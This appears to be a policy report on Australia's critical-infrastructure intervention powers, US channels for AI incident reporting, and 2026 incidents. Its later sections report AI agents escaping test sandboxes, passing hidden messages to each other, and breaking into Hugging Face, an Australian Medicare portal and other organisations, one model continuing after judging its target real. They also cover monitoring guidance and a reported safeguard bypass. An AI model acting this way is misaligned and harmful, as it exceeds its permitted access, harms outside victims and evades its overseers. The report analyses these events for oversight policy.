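Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google all opposed the intervention power while Parliament was considering it in 2020 and 2021. Their main practical concern was that outsiders could damage systems they did not understand. A cloud provider runs many customers' software on the same equipment, so an ASD engineer who disconnected a server to protect a hospital could also cut off a bank. Microsoft warned that it would be dangerous for a government to direct a company's response without full knowledge of the situation or the technology.

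The government responds that it would intervene only as a "last resort", in the words of the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre. The law firm Lander & Rogers also expected this, partly because an authorisation involves difficult legal and technical judgements in a high-risk situation. The law supports this argument, since the ASD cannot act until the minister has concluded that the company cannot or will not respond adequately and that ordering it to act would not work. The lack of any known use since 2021 also suggests restraint. But limiting when the government can intervene does not make an intervention safer, and the situations that meet the legal tests are likely to be the most confused.

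Companies also objected that the minister decides whether the tests for an intervention are met, and no judge, outside engineer or other independent party has to agree. The 2021 amendments also exempted decisions under the step-in powers from challenge under the main statute on judicial review. A company can still go to court under the constitution, but it loses the statute's simpler procedure and the right to demand written reasons. A court would often be too slow to prevent the harm. The Inspector-General can find afterwards that the ASD broke the law but cannot veto an intervention beforehand.

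The 2026 review found that this concern remained. Submissions asked for a review after each use of the powers, and Slay summarised the consensus as favouring more "oversight/transparency for exceptional powers". One submission wanted safeguards for companies that an intervention affects only indirectly, such as the other customers of a cloud provider.

The third worry was that an Australian order to a global technology company could disrupt customers abroad or conflict with another country's law, because such companies run systems that span many countries. Industry groups also feared that less restrained governments would copy the powers. The Act partly addresses the worry about effects abroad by excluding assets outside Australia, apart from some satellites and undersea cables, from its definition of a critical infrastructure asset, but its broader definition of an asset that relates to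 a sector does not repeat the exclusion. The minister must consider an order's consequences when judging whether it is proportionate, but the Act does not specifically mention customers or laws in other countries.

The companies' strongest argument is for independent review, because a requirement to consult a technical expert would add little delay and the minister could still skip this step in an extreme emergency. The government has a better reply to the concern that it could damage systems it doesn't know well, because it must first consider directing the company to do the work with its own engineers.

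### The 2026 review and the proposed changes

Jill Slay sent her review to the government on 2 February 2026. She had received 50 written submissions and 89 survey responses, and more than 600 people had attended her meetings. She concluded that the Act had made boards pay more attention to security but had become so complex that it needed a major rewrite.

After eight years of compulsory rules, about 42 per cent of survey respondents said the Act had moderately improved their organisation's security, 23 per cent said slightly and 17 per cent said not at all. These figures are only a rough guide because the respondents were a small, self-selected group, but the United States has no comparable survey for its voluntary system. Many participants thought the penalties were too weak, and one said it was "easier to pay a fine than comply". Slay recommended enforcing penalties and giving ministers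 "earlier intervention powers" over risks to infrastructure.

On 25 March 2026 the government opened a consultation on the older power to direct owners and on stricter risk-management rules, according to *Strengthening critical infrastructure resilience* (2026) by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. *Simpler framework, stronger ministerial power* (Lane, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals to expand the minister's power and toughen the penalties. Submissions closed on 1 May. The version of the Act in force in June still contained the old requirements to negotiate and obtain a security assessment.

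Many participants in Slay's review said the Act did not explicitly deal with AI. Written submissions strongly supported extending it to AI services and the largest cloud providers, and raised risks such as dependence on foreign AI companies and attackers corrupting training data. Others warned that detailed new rules would raise costs. Slay recommended that the Department of Home Affairs examine how AI relates to the Act. Gilbert + Tobin's *Independent review of the SOCI Act* points out that her report is not a government response and does not change anyone's duties. The Department of Home Affairs' *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review highlights changing risk landscape* lists AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, as an emerging risk for operators.

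### An incident at a data centre that hosts an AI model

Suppose an American developer runs its AI model in another company's data centre in Sydney. A large Australian bank uses the model to screen payments for fraud. Intruders break into the data centre and alter the model's software, which starts to block legitimate payments across the country.

The bank's payment systems almost certainly count as a critical asset, so the minister could cite the incident's effect on them to justify stepping in. The bank's regulators have no authority over the data centre's repairs, which would help the minister show that existing regulation was not enough.

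The powers can extend to the data-centre operator once the attack affects the bank, because its centre belongs to the data storage or processing sector. This applies even if the centre is not a critical asset itself. It is one only if it serves wholly or primarily governments or operators of other critical assets and handles their business critical data, and the operator knows this. A centre that mostly runs a chatbot for the public would not qualify. The secretary could ask the operator how the intruders got in, then order it to disconnect the altered software if it refused to do so itself.

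The powers probably extend to the developer as well, though no court has tested this. The Act defines a data processing service as any commercial service that processes data using computers, which seems to include paid access to an AI model. Computer programs also count as assets, so the developer would be operating an asset in the sector. A lawyer for the developer could argue that its service is not part of the Australian economy, or that the data-centre operator is the right company to direct.

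Because this is a cyber incident, the ASD could intervene if neither company could repair the damage. It could copy, alter and delete programs and data, including the model. A developer that considers its model its most valuable trade secret would have good reason to cooperate before the ASD intervened.

The answer changes with the facts:

| Situation | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders alter the model and disrupt a bank | Yes | Probably |
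| A faulty update by the developer disrupts a bank, with no attack | Yes, but the ASD cannot intervene | Probably, but the ASD cannot intervene |
| The model gives a user dangerous advice, with no effect on critical infrastructure | No | No |
| The developer finds a dangerous ability in a model at its laboratory abroad | No | No |

The case would be harder if the model broke into the bank's systems without any human telling it to. Under the Act's 2021 wording, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, the test is whether "the person is entitled to cause" access to a computer. Lawyers would have to decide whether an AI model's action counts as access caused by a person. If it does not, the government could still order the companies to act, but it could not send in the ASD.

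The last row of the table matters most to frontier AI developers. The step-in powers require an effect on infrastructure, so the Australian government could not use them to make a developer disclose a dangerous ability, delay a release or stop training a model. The minister can publicly or privately add individual assets to the Act's coverage if they are critical to the country and relate to one of the 11 sectors. This could bring a widely used model in an Australian data centre under the Act without creating an AI sector, but a model abroad would still be excluded as a foreign asset.

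The Act would also be hard to enforce against a developer with no staff or property in Australia. Its definition of an entity includes companies formed overseas, but such a developer could ignore a fine. The government would then have to work through Australian companies, for example by ordering the bank to disconnect from the model.

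## Channels between frontier AI developers and the US government

The US government has no counterpart to Australia's step-in powers, so it learns about events inside frontier AI companies mainly when the companies choose to tell it. Since 2024 it has created or promised several channels for this, but some have closed or never opened. The working channels cover different things, such as software flaws, attacks on AI systems or early access to new models. No publicly known federal channel requires developers to report dangerous incidents.

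### The AI Safety and Security Board and the DHS framework

In 2024 Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, executives from an airline and an oil company, and representatives of civil society. The board advised the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure, but joining it did not commit the AI companies to tell the department about their models.

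DHS consulted the board on a voluntary framework, published in November 2024, that set out what cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and government should each do when critical infrastructure uses AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or installation of those systems. If a hospital used an AI model to read scans, the cloud provider would check its hardware suppliers and encrypt patients' data. The developer would test the model for weaknesses and support an independent assessment if the risks were high. The hospital would secure the system and be open with the public about using it.

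Morrison Foerster thought this advice might become standard practice even under a new administration, because companies had helped to write it. But the board did not last long enough to promote it, and AI developers lost their regular meeting with the homeland security secretary less than a year after it began. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed everyone serving on the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The department listed the board for termination on 12 March, in the same notice that ended CIPAC.

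### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. DHS was to set it up with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert banks, utilities and other operators to new kinds of malware or to weaknesses in the models they use.

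On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, said a draft memo on the planned AI information-sharing centre was still going through the departments and he had no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that officials were weighing several options, wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did, and were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. AI companies, like banks, may speak less freely in a centre that officials run.

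The government is not known to have opened the AI-ISAC by late November 2026, nearly ten months after Andersen spoke. A private body uses the same name, which can make it look as if the government's centre already exists.

### CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to share information on cyber threats and plan defences with other agencies and companies. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook showing AI companies and their customers how to use the collaborative. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape the playbook in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

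The playbook explains how to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information. A developer that discovered intruders on the servers holding its models would want to know who else might see its report before contacting CISA. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect the report, but the developer can choose not to make one.

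Andersen still listed the collaborative among the agency's tools in October 2025, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). At the same conference, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said companies would share more information if they saw the government act on what they sent. The agency's loss of staff made it harder to act on that information.

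The playbook also predates the incidents of 2026, in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. A developer in that position has to report what its own product did to someone else. The victim may sue, and the 2015 law would not shield the developer from liability for the break-in.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about ways to bypass a model's safeguards, threats to their systems, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one company found a prompt that defeated its model's safeguards and would probably work on others, it could warn its competitors before the method spread.

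The agreement is the closest thing frontier AI developers have to an ISAC. But it is between companies, so a warning reaches the government only if a member passes it on separately. It also leaves out developers that do not belong to the forum, which included xAI when the agreement was signed.

The antitrust exemption in the 2015 information-sharing law might cover sharing a technique for breaking into AI systems, but it would be much harder to apply to a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies that exchange such findings have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, which leaves room for cooperation on safety but does not promise immunity in advance.

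### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Under agreements from 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

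Developers often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. This lets evaluators see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, can join the tests, which look for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in making biological and chemical weapons.

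These agreements give officials better technical information than any of the councils could, but they depend on the companies' consent, and Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis. The centre is also vulnerable to political pressure. Tom's Hardware reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had to step down as its director after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

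Testing also has a different purpose from incident reporting. An evaluator who measures how well a model breaks into a simulated network will not necessarily learn that the model broke into a real one during the company's own tests.

### The June 2026 executive order and its voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose ability to carry out cyberattacks passes a threshold that the government sets.

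Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, and the agencies use a classified test to assess the model's cyber abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as a bank looking for flaws in its own systems. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

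The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer could offer the government a single day. The period runs before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. If officials found a serious danger, they could ask the developer to delay the release, but the framework would not let them require it.

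The order directs agencies to protect the confidentiality and intellectual property of participating developers, but states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer worried about leaks would therefore need a separate contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also predicted that participants would face more probing questions about how they design and train their models. It identified other weaknesses as well. Major developers could stay out, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short.

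The framework has also been hard for outsiders to judge. The administration had finished it by 3 August and invited industry to discuss it the next day, but an official would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Keeping the test secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to score below the threshold. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend, because small developers that might want to take part need to know what they would be agreeing to, and Congress needs to know what participants have promised.

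The order's provisions on the framework deal with models before release and do not mention incident reporting. The agencies may have addressed it in the unpublished text.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The same order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the government launched as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The clearinghouse was a response to AI models that can find far more flaws than human researchers can. If several AI companies scanned the same widely used program, its maintainers, who may be volunteers, could receive hundreds of reports of the same flaws.

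Gold Eagle checks reports of software flaws and removes duplicates. A report that meets the standards then opens a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate repairs with software makers before publishing a flaw, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The White House did not name the participating companies, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Cairncross said they included developers of open-source AI models, which anyone can download and change, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

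Participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary, and banks' concerns about liability also apply to other companies, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Funding is also uncertain because the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for it in the 2027 budget, the Congressional Research Service found.

The clearinghouse handles software flaws and was not designed to investigate how a model behaved. If an AI agent broke into a company through an unknown flaw, the agent's developer could in principle report the flaw and leave out the break-in. The software's maker could then fix the flaw, but officials might not learn that an AI agent had acted on its own.

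### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, so official names changed that autumn.

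Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

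The government has no part in any of these layers. An auditor who discovered that a model had entered a hospital's network would report it to the board committee, and the company would decide whether to tell CISA. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Officials therefore could not easily compare two companies' audits even if they saw both.

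The companies also promised to meet and agree on standards, and the Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Like the CIPAC charter, the Accord cannot give those meetings antitrust protection. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a change of direction since June, when Trump ordered a system for government scrutiny of new models, to an arrangement he called "self-policing".

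### The October guidance on testing AI agents

Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had escaped from sandboxes, the closed computer environments in which companies test them. On 16 October, CISA, the NSA and CAISI (by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) responded with joint guidance. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called it the government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes.

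The agencies advised developers to restrict what a model can reach during a test and to monitor it with separate tools. They also advised developers to search their test systems for hidden notes or messages that agents could use to work together, and to write rules for when to shut down a test or a model. They recommended that senior executives hear about the risks before anyone restarts a paused project.

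The agencies also warned against relying only on AI to supervise AI. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. The guidance also recommends independent auditors. Critics have complained that developers turn to a small group of non-profits, including METR, when they could hire established cybersecurity firms.

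Developers can ignore all of this advice, and the agencies cannot inspect a test environment to see whether anyone followed it. The advice could still put some indirect pressure on developers, because after another escape a court or a board committee could ask why the company had disregarded published federal guidance.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that its job was to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring, or until about 1 February 2027.

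CISA had no visible role in the group when Trump announced it or a month later. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA runs the collaborative, receives Gold Eagle reports and knows the sector councils. It may be involved in private, but so far the officials publicly leading the work on AI incidents are not from CISA, the agency that operators usually call.

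At the group's meeting on 12 November, its vice chair, Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Department of War, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report. Members also discussed how infrastructure operators could report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

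Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) found no reported decisions or timetable, and the government did not explain whether reporting would be voluntary. It was also unclear whether the legal protection under discussion would replace the 2015 information-sharing law or add to it. Infobae cites The Next Web's argument that the industry is unlikely to volunteer bad news. Developers disclosed several incidents in 2026, but often weeks or months late.

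A reporting standard for AI would have to define what counts as an incident, how soon a company must report it and to whom, as the rules for American banks and Australian operators already do. It would also need a rule for cases without a victim, such as an agent that leaves its sandbox and is stopped before it does damage.

### Pressure from outside the channels

In 2026 the government used other powers to restrict AI developers. The administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Gold reported an export control ban on the company, later lifted, which was probably the same episode. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware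 reported, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian".

These episodes could make developers cooperate more readily through the voluntary channels, because they know officials can block a release. Developers may also volunteer less information, because anything they reveal could lead to a ban. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance, but there is no public evidence yet on which effect is stronger.

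Export controls also cannot replace a reporting duty, because they limit who may receive a technology, and officials have to know about a danger before they can use the controls.

The June order adds another reason for caution. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, but it does not address a developer whose agent broke in without instructions. A company's lawyers might want to know whether the order covers such a case before they let anyone report one.

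### The channels compared

Most of these channels work through meetings or planned tests. A developer that discovered its agent inside another company's network could call CISA's operations centre at any hour, but no federal channel sets a deadline for that call. The table is current as of late November 2026, and "not public" means that the organisers have not published the terms.

| Channel | Who convenes it | Who takes part | What they share | Legal protection | Outside office hours | Power to compel developers |
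|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | DHS, with CAISI and the national cyber director | Nobody yet | Planned: threats to and from AI systems | 2015 law, for cyber threat data | Not open | None announced |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | CISA | Agencies and companies, including AI firms | Cyber threats and incidents | 2015 law, for cyber threat data | Yes, through CISA's operations centre | None |
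| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Developers that belong to it | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities | 2015 law, for cyber threat data | Not public | None |
| CAISI testing agreements | Commerce Department | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Models before and after release | Terms of each agreement | Not an emergency service | None |
| Covered frontier model framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Developers that volunteer | Models before release to trusted partners | Confidentiality terms, not public | Not public | None |
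| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | AI developers, infrastructure operators and software makers | Software flaws | 2015 law, for cyber threat data | Not public | None |
| White House Accord | The signatory companies | Six companies | Safety standards and practices | None | No | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | White House | Senior officials, who consult companies and others | Policy advice; incident reporting under discussion | Under discussion | None announced | None announced |

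## AI incidents of 2026: who was told, when and through which channel

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems, which neither company had intended. There was no federal deadline for reporting, so each developer chose when to tell the victims, the government and the public. OpenAI told one victim after nine days and another after 83. Anthropic did not discover its cases for about three months.

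### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them an unreleased research model, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off. From 8 July some agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for material that would help them complete the tests. They took login credentials and copied four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

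After stopping the attack, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had told law enforcement. It blamed an autonomous AI agent but could not say whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the tests, which they began shutting down about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

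OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after someone had notified the FBI, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The first report probably came from Hugging Face, which had gone to law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI said it had also communicated with law enforcement "and other government authorities", and an unnamed source said OpenAI had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, a White House official told Reuters in CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*.

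It is not publicly known when CISA learned of the attack or who told it, and neither company was required to notify the agency. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI named its outside investigators and several of the companies involved, but no government agency.

The agents had also used an account at an unnamed organisation to store stolen credentials, and had taken over a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal. OpenAI has not published the dates when it told those affected. On 5 July its staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server running JFrog software, and OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in that software the next day. Software companies have well-established practices for reporting flaws, but had none for reporting that an agent had escaped from a test.

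### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and getting internet access that the test rules did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. After the server takeover in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages mattered.

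OpenAI accepted that "some early signals" could have triggered a quicker response. It estimated that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. It now plans to set thresholds for escalating an agent's misbehaviour and to specify who decides when to notify affected companies.

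In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and begun testing the site as early as 13 May. Experts who reviewed his evidence saw no sign of a successful break-in at that stage. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went further than OpenAI's August report described, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI then privately notified Hugging Face of the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged, about four months after it began.

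Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the May activity could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, since OpenAI would have had nearly two months to close the gaps in its sandbox. Hugging Face could also have noticed the activity in May, but there is no public sign that it did.

### The intrusions during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic found that three of its models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April, and published the findings on 30 July. The tests required the models to find hidden data on simulated networks built by Irregular, an AI security firm. According to Anthropic's instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected.

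In the worst case, the model Opus 4.7 got into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It was also the only model that continued its attack after concluding that its target was probably real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In another case, the model Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and the package ran on 15 outside computers. The library's security systems removed it after about an hour, but nobody traced it to Anthropic.

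O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and admitted that it could have done more to review network logs and records of the tests. It discovered the connection error in the week before its public announcement, but the published accounts do not establish when it told the victims or the government.

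### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during internal training and testing. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it got around the controls on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files there. OpenAI and the Australian government found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

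OpenAI found the intrusion during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. The email described the problem as a "security vulnerability", but did say that an OpenAI model had found the flaw and used it to read files on the server.

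Documents that the government gave to Parliament on 23 November show what happened next, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. All dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI's email arrives |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security team reads it in a daily check |
| 14 September | After a weekend, staff start to test whether the flaw is real |
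| 15 September | They confirm it, rate the incident "low" impact, tell the ASD and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it from New York, where it is still 23 September |

The Australian government caused some of the delay. Services Australia took five days to tell the ASD and nine to reach the prime minister's office. Its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, because a minister's staff worried that the company might announce it first.

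Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an "unacceptable" way, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", and promised immediate notice and regular updates in future, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He agreed that OpenAI should have contacted officials directly and said it had treated the breach as a technical matter, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish report based on the Guardian's coverage.

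Kwon's explanation fits the email, which reads like a routine report to a software maker, but it does not explain why the report took four weeks. OpenAI may have been checking its findings or deciding what to admit, and the public documents do not show which.

### How long each step took

The table counts days from the start of each intrusion. For Anthropic it counts from the earliest case, which the company dated only to April, so those figures are ranges.

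| | Hugging Face (11 July) | Medicare portal (18 June) | Anthropic's tests (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer discovers its agents' role | 9 | 54 at most | About 80 to 115 |
| Developer tells the victim | 9 | 83 | Not known |
| Government learns | 5 at most, from Hugging Face; 9 to 12, from OpenAI | 83 (Services Australia), 88 (ASD), 92 (prime minister's office) | Not known |
| Public learns | 5, from Hugging Face; 10, from OpenAI | 97 | 91 to 120 |

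Late detection explains most of these delays. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and announced its role a day later. In the Medicare case, however, OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia.

The table also leaves out intrusions that the developers have not found or disclosed. Outside researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI acknowledged some such incidents only after others had reported them publicly, according to The Straits Times. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's staff had been slow to realise that its AI was responsible.

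### What an ISAC or a council could have changed

An ISAC might have shortened the Hugging Face case by several days. If Hugging Face had shared the technical traces of the attack with AI companies, as banks do through FS-ISAC, OpenAI might have recognised the name of its own server before 20 July. OpenAI could then have stopped agents that were still attacking its own network on 19 July. The time saved would depend on when Hugging Face found the server's name, which neither company has made public. Hugging Face would also have needed to belong to the ISAC, and it was not a member of the developers' own Frontier Model Forum.

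Business Standard reported that Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to analyse the attack after the safeguards on American companies' models blocked its requests. A centre with contacts at each developer could arrange emergency access for victims that need to examine malicious code. Developers would have to agree in advance on how to check that whoever asked was really a victim.

Anthropic's review is the best evidence for sharing warnings. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement, having missed the intrusions for about three months. If OpenAI had warned other developers in late May, when its staff first saw agents get onto the internet, Anthropic might have checked its tests almost two months sooner, though too late to prevent the April intrusion. But a centre for sharing warnings can pass on only what its members recognise as a problem, and OpenAI's staff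 had not recognised the agents' internet access as one.

In Australia, a centre could probably have supplied a better address than a public inbox. A call to the ASD on 10 September would have saved five days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, or made the company call in August.

Only a deadline would have prevented that last delay. If the 36-hour limit for American banks had applied to AI developers and run from 12 August, Australia would have been told by 14 August, almost four weeks earlier than it was. The rule would have needed to cover foreign victims and intrusions that seem minor, since Services Australia itself rated this one as low impact.

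A deadline would have made little difference to OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face unless the rule covered sandbox escapes that had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report by early July, when it found that agents had taken over one of its own servers. An SCC could help define reportable incidents in advance, although its members would have an interest in keeping the definition narrow.

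### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, the federal government compelled a developer to restrict access to its models because of a reported weakness in one model's safeguards, not an intrusion. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the company received a Commerce Department export control directive requiring it to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model for cybersecurity work. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

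The government believed it had a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, an article on the technology site Devtake that cites 9to5Mac. *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026), a blog post by the security company Bright Defense, traces the discovery to security testing by Amazon. It is unclear who told the Commerce Department. Anthropic replied that officials had shown it no evidence of a broad method for defeating the safeguards.

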